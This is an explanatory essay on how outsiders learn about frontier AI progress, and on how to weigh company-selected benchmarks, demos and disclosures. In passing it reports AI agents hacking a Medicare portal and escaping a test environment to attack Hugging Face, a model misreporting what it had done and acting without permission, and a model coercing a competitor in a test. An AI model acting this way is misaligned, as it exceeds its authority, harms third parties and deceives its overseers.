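# How outsiders learn about frontier AI progress through company-controlled channels

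## What outsiders can see of frontier AI, and who decides

A few companies build the most capable AI systems, and everyone else learns about those systems mostly from the companies. An outsider is anyone who has to judge a company's AI without working there, such as a journalist, analyst, official or independent researcher. Outsiders depend on company-controlled channels, in which the company decides the content, timing or audience of the information. Much news coverage also relies on industry sources. The companies don't really dispute this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, introduced *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* with the words "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs."

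A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not its company has released it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Benchmarks become less useful as scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020, scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, close to the limit of about 93% set by errors in the questions. Companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A harness is the software and settings used to run a model in a test, including the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget. It affects scores enough that Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives separate forecasts for models with basic and optimised harnesses. A system card is the report a company publishes with a model, describing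 its tests, risks and safeguards.

### The channels

| Channel | Who chooses the content | What an outsider can check | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The company | Whether the public model can do the same thing | At release, if there is one |
| Press briefing | The company, apart from the reporters' questions | Little beyond the fact that the company said it | After release |
| Launch post with scores | The company | Price and speed; scores on public benchmarks | Same day for price, days or weeks for scores |
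| System card | The company, within its own policies and some legal duties | The reasoning; those tests that work on the public model | Days for the reasoning, weeks for the tests |
| Selected early users | The company picks the users, who then speak for themselves | The users' accounts, by asking them | Weeks or months |
| Executive interview | The executive and the interviewer | Specific predictions, once they fall due | Months or years |
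| Private briefing of officials | The company | Nothing, until an official talks or documents come out | Months, if ever |
| Leak | The leaker, or chance | Whether the material is genuine | Hours or days, if the company confirms it |
| Public access to the model | The outsider | Whatever the public version can do | Same day |

OpenAI used several of these channels in launching GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 it told the news site Axios, in an exclusive, that it "cannot rule out" that the coming model had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in OpenAI's own risk framework (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, according to the reporter Deepa Seetharaman, company officials called Astra significantly more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model at the time. The public got access to Astra on 3 September. During the 27 days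 between the exclusive and the release, the public could verify little beyond the fact that OpenAI had made the statement.

GPT-6 Astra's release came with a demonstration video. Axios described it in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026): the model formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court. Anyone with access could now try similar tasks. The same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that models were becoming "superhuman" in some capabilities, according to Axios in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). He may well be right, but his remark is too general to test.

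Launch posts mix claims that outsiders can check with claims they can't. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens (fragments of text), which customers can confirm from their first bill. It also reports that the models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Outsiders can check the formal proof by computer if the company shares it, but they have to take the company's word for the 30 hours and for how much people helped. They also have to trust its report that unnamed testers found that the models communicate more clearly.

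System cards disclose more, and outsiders read them closely. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) went through the card for those two models within two days of their launch and, in one heading, accused Anthropic of gaslighting readers about an autonomy risk. A careful reader can challenge a card's arguments without access to the model, but test results are harder to challenge. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls the model significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), citing offline tests and its programme of internal and external testing. Outsiders can attempt jailbreaks themselves, but they cannot rerun the offline tests.

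Sometimes the public cannot try a model. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to more than 40 organisations, as Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Those organisations could test it on their own work, which is a real check, but Anthropic chose them. Everyone else had to rely on the system card. Axios used it in *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) to describe a test in which the model, playing a business executive, turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer and threatened to cut off its supply.

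Mythos became public by accident. On 26 March, 12 days before the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported on a data leak that included a draft blog post, in which Anthropic described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic lost control of the timing, but the description was still its own launch copy, so the leak was better evidence that the model existed than that it was as good as the draft claimed.

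Public access is the only channel that lets outsiders choose the questions. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used it to measure how useful public models are for AI research. Safeguards can limit what outsiders learn this way. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable, the version open to everyone, has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, so outsiders who test it in those fields are partly measuring the safeguards. Outsiders can do more with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that researchers can modify and study these models more freely than closed ones (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

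### What stays hidden

Outsiders' largest blind spot is the models that companies use internally and have not released. Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said that both companies hold models "far more powerful" than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Outsiders already knew that such models existed, but had no idea how large the gap was. In August an Anthropic risk report had mentioned a "Model 2" that appeared to be stronger than Mythos and that the company did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

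Ten days after the Axios story, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published internal figures from the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Anthropic has an in-house index, the AECI, that combines many benchmarks into one score. Fable 5.2, the best publicly available Claude model, scores 179.4, and an internal model from November scores 186.3. In *Seth Lifland's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, Lifland (2026) compared the difference to the step between two earlier releases, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which suggests that "far more powerful" means about one good upgrade on this index.

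The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), based on Kaplan's charts, that an internal model from September had already scored 181.8. The model that customers received on 9 November was therefore weaker, by Anthropic's own measure, than one the company had about two months earlier, so outsiders who judged the frontier by the models on sale would have underestimated it even on launch day.

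Anthropic computed all these scores itself, and the harness affects comparisons with rivals. Kaplan's charts put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4, but Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and the OpenAI models in their public one. Outsiders have even less evidence about OpenAI's unreleased work. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of an unreleased model, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. On OpenAI's own code, the loss was 0.732, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra (lower is better). The unreleased model is probably stronger, but outsiders cannot work out by how much. 机器之心 notes that three successive Claude Sonnet models had the same loss while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

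Some models never reach the public. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the release (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*), and OpenAI confirmed this the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). At least part of the Journal's account came from OpenAI itself. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in an interview with the paper that the model had got worse in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had or had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Both claims are specific enough to test, but the public can't test them without access to the model.

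Outsiders had also misjudged how much computing goes into a frontier model. Analysts use training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOPs), to guess at what companies are doing, and two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for regulation. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. This error could easily have led people to underestimate AI progress, because anyone who thought a frontier model required 10²⁶ operations would have expected strong models to be rarer and easier to spot than they are.

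In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the word "most" in the correction leaves open the possibility that Mythos and Fable, the largest Claude models, used more. Only Anthropic could settle the matter, by publishing a table.

Outsiders also learn about frontier AI from accidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that operates computers by itself, hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and accessed non-public files, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The Australian government learned of the breach in September. The public learned of it when the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described it in a speech at the United Nations; he also complained to Altman about the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth (2026) in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare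 "unacceptable"*. OpenAI may not have been responsible for all of the delay, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites emails and texts that reveal delays within the Australian government as well.

Even a company may not know what its own AI systems are doing. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI took a week to find out that its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the models that played a key role was unreleased, and OpenAI had not publicly named it.

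### Why companies hold information back

Preventing misuse is the easiest reason to defend for restricting access. If a model can find security holes that nobody has fixed, a public release gives that ability to attackers and defenders at the same time. Anthropic planned to give defenders a head start with Mythos Preview, which required other people to wait. Publishing the details of an unfixed hole would do similar harm.

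Trade secrets and competition are harder to separate. Companies usually keep training compute confidential for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In that article, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that publishing the figure put the company at a competitive disadvantage, but argued that the issue had become too important for secrecy. A month earlier, Anthropic had withheld other information. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with close access like that of embedded evaluators (outside assessors working inside a company). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That motive is commercial, but it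 is also a safety motive for anyone who thinks the AI race is already too fast.

The law also limits what companies disclose. Privacy rules protect what users type, securities rules restrict what a company may say while it is selling shares (Anthropic went public in autumn 2026), and lawyers tend to advise companies not to discuss an incident that may end in court.

These are good reasons, and outsiders should not treat every silence as a cover-up, but they cannot tell a redaction that protects a trade secret from one that protects a reputation. METR was at least able to report that there had been redactions and that they left its highest-level conclusions intact. The Australian delay is harder to excuse, because neither misuse nor competition explains why the owner of a hacked system should wait three months to hear about it.

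### The order in which a claim arrives

Outsiders usually first learn of a new claim through a demonstration or someone's description of one. Reporters and early users publish their accounts around the same time, often under an embargo, an agreement to receive information early and publish nothing before a set time. The order can vary, and with GPT-6 Astra the briefing came almost four weeks before the video. The company then publishes benchmark scores in its launch post. If the model is public, outsiders test it over the next days and weeks, and some of the scores turn out differently in another harness. Outsiders may never get to test claims about internal models, training and accidents.

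## How much to believe evidence chosen by the company it favours

Lawrence Chan, who works on evaluating models, found in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) that headline claims in launch posts often mislead, but that claims about particular benchmark results are "almost always correct". Companies can still mislead readers by leaving results out. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4o, for example, covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used to launch the rival Claude 3. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse on the other four, but readers couldn't tell from the post.

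Those six scores were filtered evidence, meaning true evidence selected by someone who wants readers to draw a particular conclusion. The model really did get those scores, so ignoring them would be a mistake, but so would reading them as if a neutral person had picked the benchmarks.

### The rule behind the report

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a salesman with a closed box that may contain a diamond. The law forbids him to lie, but he can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If the buyer treats every such remark as if she had noticed the sign herself, a salesman with enough signs to choose from can make her believe whatever he likes.

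Yudkowsky handles this by asking how the speaker decides what to report. Suppose a coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, and both are equally likely. Somebody flips it ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips, however they landed, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, bringing them to 8 to 1. But if the speaker reports every head and never mentions tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

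The Monty Hall problem works the same way. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which has money behind it, and the host opens another door to reveal an empty room. She should switch if the host always opens an empty door, but stay if he opens one only when she has already picked the money. She sees the same empty room in both cases, so she needs to know the host's rule to decide.

For a company's claim, the calculation is that a reader's odds after a report equal the odds before it, multiplied by this ratio:

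P(company publishes this report, if the claim is true) ÷ P(company publishes this report, if the claim is false)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a company would publish a report if a claim about its progress were true, divided by the probability that it would publish the same report if the claim were false. If the company would publish the same thing either way, the ratio is 1 and the reader has learned nothing about the claim, even if every word of the report is accurate.

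### Ten benchmarks and four charts

Suppose there are ten benchmarks, and a new model is either strong or weak compared with its main rival. A strong model beats the rival on each benchmark with probability 0.7, and a weak one with probability 0.4. The launch post charts four of the benchmarks, and the new model wins on all four.

If somebody picked the four benchmarks at random, a strong model would win them all with probability 0.7⁴, or 0.240, and a weak one with probability 0.4⁴, or 0.026. Four wins would therefore favour "strong" by (0.7/0.4)⁴, or about 9.4 to 1. A reader who started at even odds should be about 90% confident after four wins that the model is strong.

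Now suppose the company ran all ten benchmarks and always shows four charts, choosing wins where it can. All four charts will show wins if the model won at least four of the ten benchmarks. The probability of exactly k wins is C(10,k) × pᵏ × (1−p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10,k) is the number of ways to choose k benchmarks from ten and p is the model's chance of winning each one. Summing this for k = 0 to 3 gives the probability of fewer than four wins, which is 0.011 for a strong model and 0.382 for a weak one. So a strong model gets four winning charts with probability 0.989 and a weak one with probability 0.618. The ratio is about 1.6 to 1, so a reader who sees four wins should be only 62% confident that the model is strong.

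A company could also follow a more forthcoming rule and show every win. Four charts would then mean exactly four wins and six losses, which is a poor result.

| How the company chose the charts | Probability if strong | Probability if weak | What four wins are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at random | 0.240 | 0.026 | 9.4 to 1 for strong |
| Always four, wins where possible | 0.989 | 0.618 | 1.6 to 1 for strong |
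| Every win and nothing else | 0.037 | 0.251 | 6.8 to 1 for weak |

Outsiders rarely know which rule the company used. For someone who thinks that random choice and picking wins are equally likely, the ratio is 1.9, much closer to the 1.6 for picked wins than to the 9.4 for random choice. This is because a company that picks its wins nearly always has four to show, while one that chooses at random seldom does, so a post with four wins is a sign that the company picked them. Even a moderate suspicion of selection therefore makes a short row of wins much weaker evidence.

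The evidence quickly regains its value as the company shows more results. If the company always shows its best eight of ten and all eight are wins, the ratio is 31 to 1, because a weak model would hardly ever win that many. Losses are also informative. If a company always shows wins when it has them, and it shows three wins and a loss, it must have had only three wins, and the odds are 24 to 1 in favour of a weak model.

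How much to believe the evidence depends most on how many results the company had to choose from. With forty benchmarks, even a weak model would almost always win on four, and charts of those wins would be no evidence that it is strong. The same problem arises when a company tests many private variants of a model and publishes the best.

The example overstates the strength of the company's evidence by treating the benchmarks as independent. A model that wins on one coding test will probably win on the next, so four real wins provide weaker evidence than the 9.4 to 1 ratio suggests, even when nobody has selected them.

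### Why silence is only sometimes bad news

A result that economists call unravelling suggests that none of this should matter for long. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Suppose that companies have test scores from 1 to 5, all equally common, and can withhold their scores but can't lie about them. If readers assume that a silent company is average, a 3, companies with a 4 or 5 will publish. The silent companies now average 2, so those with a 3 publish as well. The remaining 1s and 2s average 1.5, so the 2s publish too. In the end, only the 1s stay silent, so readers can tell that a silent company scored 1.

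Outsiders can't always read a missing AI benchmark as a bad result, because they may not know whether the company has a result to publish. Ronald Dye pointed out this gap in the argument in 1985. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and one company in four never ran the test. Companies that score below 33 can then stay silent, because readers can't tell them from the untested companies. Half of the silent companies are untested and would average 50, and the other half are hiding scores that average 17. Readers who assume a silent company would score 33 are therefore right on average, and no company below that has a reason to publish. A third of the companies with a result can hide it, even though every reader is perfectly rational.

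Real readers are less sceptical than that. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment using a simple game in which senders chose whether to disclose private information to receivers. Theory predicts full disclosure, but senders passed on good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were correct on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least when they got no repeated feedback. In the five-score example, if readers value silence at 2.5, companies with a 1 or a 2 stay quiet and readers overrate them by one point on average.

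The lack of feedback should worry people who follow AI. Outsiders seldom find out later what a company left out of a launch post, so they have few chances to learn how much it usually withholds. Honest reasons for secrecy, such as preventing misuse, make this even harder to judge.

Dye's argument suggests that silence deserves the most suspicion when the company almost certainly has the result. If it published a benchmark score for its previous model and omits one for the new model, it can hardly claim that it doesn't know how to run the test. There may still be an innocent explanation, as with MMLU, which companies dropped when scores got close to the maximum. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concluded that policymakers should help customers to interpret silence. For AI, a complete list of the tests that each company ran would be a good start, even without the scores, because outsiders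 could then tell a company that withheld a result from one that never ran the test.

### What selection did to antidepressant trials

To measure the effect of selection, someone has to see all of a company's results, not only the published ones. This is sometimes possible in medicine, because drug companies seeking US approval must register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), fix their methods in advance and submit all the results. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published. The files covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients.

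The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in articles that, in the authors' opinion, presented them as successes, and only three appeared as failures. A doctor who read everything in print would have found that 94% of the trials were positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% positive.

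The 11 converted trials are the closest parallel to a launch post. Each had failed on the main outcome that the company had told the FDA it would measure. The published article then put a different, favourable result in its place. Nine of the articles left out the original outcome altogether, so a reader could have checked every number in them without noticing anything wrong.

Selection had a much smaller effect on how well the drugs seemed to work. Turner and colleagues measured the benefit over placebo in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. The benefit was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the journals overstated it by 32%. For individual drugs, the overstatement ranged from 11% to 69%. But all 12 drugs beat placebo when the researchers pooled the full data, so a reader who dismissed the journals and concluded that the drugs did nothing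 would also have been wrong.

The counts also show how reliable a single article was. The FDA agreed with the journals about 37 of the 48 trials they presented as successes (77%), and about all three they presented as failures. Readers could therefore take a reported failure at face value.

Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had turned them down, so the companies may not have done all the selecting. A later analysis, *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments*, followed 105 antidepressant trials and found that results were filtered at several stages. Of the 52 trials that were not positive, 25 were published. Ten of those were reported as positive, and another five had summaries that put a favourable spin on the result. The other ten plainly reported a failure.

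The bias also shrank over time. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, and found that journals had reported 47% of the unsuccessful trials accurately, up from 11% for the older ones. The inflation in the drugs' measured benefit halved, from 0.10 to 0.05, and they found no sign of selective reporting for the two newest drugs. In the meantime, leading journals had started requiring companies to register trials in advance, and a 2007 law had made registration compulsory for many trials. The researchers think these rules played a major part, but acknowledge that bad publicity might have produced much of the improvement anyway.

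The 32% can't be assumed to hold for AI benchmarks, because even among psychiatric drugs the bias was smaller for schizophrenia and anxiety than for depression. But selection distorted the number of successes far more than the size of the effect, and that pattern probably does carry over. A launch post's claim that a model won on 11 of 12 benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence than a very large lead on a test that everybody uses.

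### The cost of believing too little

People who have learned about filtered evidence can use the idea to reject any claim, which Yudkowsky warns against and calls a "Fully General Counterargument". An outsider who answers every announcement with "they would say that" has stopped learning from announcements, and would have missed real progress over the past two years.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd reckons that someone who took a company leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done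 pretty well.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
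| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most people did on both benchmarks in the table, but his forecasts were still far too low. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving the maths problem by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected it. When he predicted it in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Marcus could point to plenty of past hype, but that wasn't evidence of how fast AI was improving at mathematics.

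Other scorecards only partly agree with this. Epoch AI, a research group, looked at a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median was close on most benchmarks. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median was 20 points too low. So people who paid attention could forecast one year ahead reasonably well, and most of the error in Todd's table comes from longer forecasts and from mathematics.

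Forecasts could also be too fast, as in AI 2027, a widely read scenario from 2025 that described an especially rapid takeoff. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's authors, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%. Yet the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, putting it at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at around $65 billion.

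Company leaders' record looks worse in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger. Four of the five predictions it had settled by August 2026 had missed. They included forecasts by Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code, and by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site picks the "loudest" predictions, so its sample is also filtered, in favour of bold ones. It also grades predictions by their dates, so a leader whose forecasts all came true six months late would score zero, whereas Todd's stretched timetable would allow for most of that delay.

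Todd's scoring can show only so much about company claims. It covers one period of unusually fast progress, and a slowdown would have made the sceptics look right. It also concerns predictions, whereas a launch post describes a model that already exists. A company could be right about where AI will be in a year and still exaggerate how good its current product is. And although people who doubted that AI would soon solve hard maths problems were badly wrong, most forecasters, Todd among them, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

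### A separate discount for each kind of claim

Readers can estimate how much to discount each kind of claim by asking what the company would have published if the truth had been less favourable to it.

A company's reported score on a standard benchmark needs little discount. Companies seldom invent scores, though outside tests sometimes give lower ones. Comparisons with rivals need more discount, because the company chose the rivals, the benchmarks and often the harness. Chan advises believing large gaps and disregarding small ones, and he considers differences of less than one percentage point meaningless. When a company's leader forecasts what AI will be able to do, recent experience suggests expecting it later, and perhaps in a narrower form, rather than dismissing the forecast. Forecasts about jobs and growth deserve more doubt.

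When a claim is about danger, the company may prefer the result to look weak. Chan describes an OpenAI study of whether GPT-4 could help people plan a biological attack. The researchers divided the task into five parts and reported no statistically significant effect, but they had applied a correction meant for five unrelated questions, which made significance much harder to reach. According to Chan, the parts added together did show a significant effect for experts. A reader who automatically discounted OpenAI's claims about its model's abilities would have made the error worse, because the study had already understated those abilities.

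Admissions need the least discount, like the three published failures among the antidepressant trials. OpenAI had just cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra when it said that the model had become less honest about its own work, and it is hard to see what the company gained by making the model sound worse than it was. Its earlier statement that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra is harder to judge. The warning came with a slower release, but OpenAI was also telling customers and investors that the model was extraordinarily powerful. It might have made the statement out of caution or for publicity, so the statement alone should not have changed anyone's view much in either direction.

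## Judging a product demonstration

A demonstration shows that a system did something at least once, under conditions the company chose. If people doubted that AI could do the task at all, one genuine success should change their minds. But most viewers want to know whether the system would do their own task on the first attempt, and one success is weak evidence of that.

### Seven questions

Viewers can often answer the earlier questions on this list by watching closely, but the later ones usually require an answer from the company or access to the model.

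1. Was it live? A company can't throw away a failure that the audience has already seen, so a live success is worth much more than a filmed one. The company can still rehearse, though, and run the model on special equipment.
2. Did anyone cut the film or speed it up? Speeding it up hides only how slow the model is. A cut can hide a failed attempt, a hint or a wrong answer.
3. What did the model really receive? If it got a typed question and a photograph, the film is evidence about typed questions and photographs, even if viewers saw someone talking to a camera.
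4. How many attempts did it take? Without this number, viewers know that the success rate is above zero and little else.
5. Did a person help? Help includes hints, worked examples, repairs to the output, and taking over when the system gets stuck. Viewers then see the joint work of a person and a model, and can't tell how much the model contributed.
6. Who chose the task? A company that looked for a suitable task has shown that the model can do that one. A task from a stranger is better evidence about the next task.
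7. Can an outsider repeat it today? If so, a few attempts of one's own are worth more than the answers to the other six questions.

If a company refuses to answer a question about its demonstration, that is mild evidence that the less flattering answer is true, for the same reason that its silence about a benchmark can be.

### How many takes?

If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, the chance that it fails 20 times in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A film crew that records 20 attempts therefore has about an 88% chance of getting at least one good take. In general, a model with success rate p has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts.

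| Success rate | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Suppose a viewer thinks the model is equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% success rate. If the company promised to show a single take whatever happened, a success favours the higher rate by 9 to 1. A success picked from 20 takes favours it by only 1.1 to 1, because a model with the lower rate would still succeed at least once in 20 takes about 88% of the time.

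Cuts matter even more when a task has several steps. Suppose there are six steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will complete all six in one unbroken take about 5% of the time. If the crew films each step separately and allows three tries at each, it will end up with a complete film about 67% of the time. A long unbroken take is therefore much better evidence than a montage of the same steps.

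The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, which isn't quite true of real attempts. A model that can't process video will fail however often the crew tries, and a crew that rewrites its instructions after every failure improves its chances. A caption giving the number of attempts would help viewers more than the formula does.

### Google's "hands-on" with Gemini

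On 6 December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini model with a video called "Hands-on with Gemini", which got a million views within about a day, according to TechCrunch. The video showed a person's hands at a desk, drawing, moving cups and holding up toys. Gemini seemed to watch through a camera, listen to the person's questions and answer aloud immediately.

There was no spoken conversation, and Gemini did not process any video. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had made the film by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text", according to Pixel Envy's *Google's Tricky Gemini Demo*. Google's blog post *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), published on the day of the launch, showed many of the images and written prompts. TechCrunch, BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* and DailyAI's *Did Google cheat with the impressive Gemini demo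 video?* (2023) compared these with the film.

| Scene | What viewers saw | What Google gave the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | Gemini names the game after watching silent gestures | One image with all three gestures, and the words "Hint: it's a game" |
| Planets | Someone asks whether three drawings are in the correct order | A similar question, plus an instruction to consider distance from the sun |
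| Ball and cups | Gemini follows a ball under moving cups | The starting position and two solved examples, then stills of a third swap |
| Map | Gemini invents a guess-the-country game | The rules of the game and an example round |
| Rubber duck | Gemini identifies the material after a squeeze and a remark about the squeak | A still image, then a written note that the duck squeaks |
| Toy cars | Someone asks which car would go faster | A question about which car is more aerodynamic, with a request for visual details |

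The hints probably mattered. When Gemini saw the three hand gestures one at a time, it described the fist as a person knocking on a wooden door. Chen also admitted that Gemini sometimes lost track of the ball when someone swapped two empty cups, but he didn't give a success rate.

Chen's post describes only "some of the prompting approaches" behind Google's film, so a scene may have used a different prompt from the published one. TechCrunch noticed that the post doesn't explain the opening scene, in which Gemini comments on a duck as someone sketches it. The day after the launch, Oriol Vinyals, who co-led Gemini, posted a second clip in which Gemini ordered the planets correctly without the hint about the sun, although its instructions said it was an expert on planets. Each reply took four or five seconds, according to Android Authority's *Google's Gemini AI is impressive, but that viral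 demo isn't completely real* (2023).

Google had disclosed a good deal. The video's opening text said that the company had been showing Gemini "a series of images". The law firm Kelley Drye notes that the video also carried the words "Sequences shortened throughout", and that the description underneath disclosed the reduced delays and shortened answers and linked to Chen's post. A curious viewer could have learned nearly everything on the first day. But most people would have had to click "more" to see the description, and it mentioned only the cuts and the speed, which were the least important changes. A launch-day post on X, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*, had invited people to see Gemini's capabilities "in action".

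Vinyals defended the video, saying that the prompts and outputs were real and that it showed what products built with Gemini "could look like". A few days later, Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, called it "completely real" (Robison 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). TechCrunch had said that Google "faked" the video, and a spokesperson asked it to change the word. "Faked" is a reasonable description of the conversation, but not of the answers, which Gemini apparently did produce.

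The abilities that Google's model really had were also the less novel ones. DailyAI pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4 could already identify the duck drawing, and the BBC judged the two models' abilities very similar once it knew that Google had used still images and written prompts. A model that could follow live video and speech would have been a big advance, but Google had created the appearance of that ability by editing.

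Some of the criticism was also too hasty. DailyAI asked Bard, Google's chatbot, the car question, and Bard chose the wrong car. But Bard was running Gemini Pro, and the film probably showed the stronger Gemini Ultra, which the public couldn't use until the following year.

No advertising body ruled on whether the video was misleading. The National Advertising Division, which monitors American advertising for the industry, opened an inquiry, and Google agreed to unlist the video so it would no longer appear in searches. People can still watch it alongside the blog post. The division "did not review the claims on their merits", according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024).

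Google did later develop the abilities shown in the film. In *I tried 8 of our newest AI products and updates*, Gartenberg (2024) tried Project Astra, a Google prototype, about six months after the film. It handled speech and live video together and guessed what he was drawing, adding to its guesses as he added lines. He was writing for Google about a demonstration at Google's own event, but outsiders no longer have to rely on such accounts. The programming guide *Using Gemini For Both Images and Text (Multimodal Capabilities)* uses a Gemini model that accepts video and audio files, so any developer can test one. The film was a misleading description of Gemini in December 2023 but a good forecast of what Google would have by the middle of 2024, so someone who concluded from the scandal that Google was years away from such a product would have been wrong.

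### Tesla, Duplex, "Air Head" and Devin

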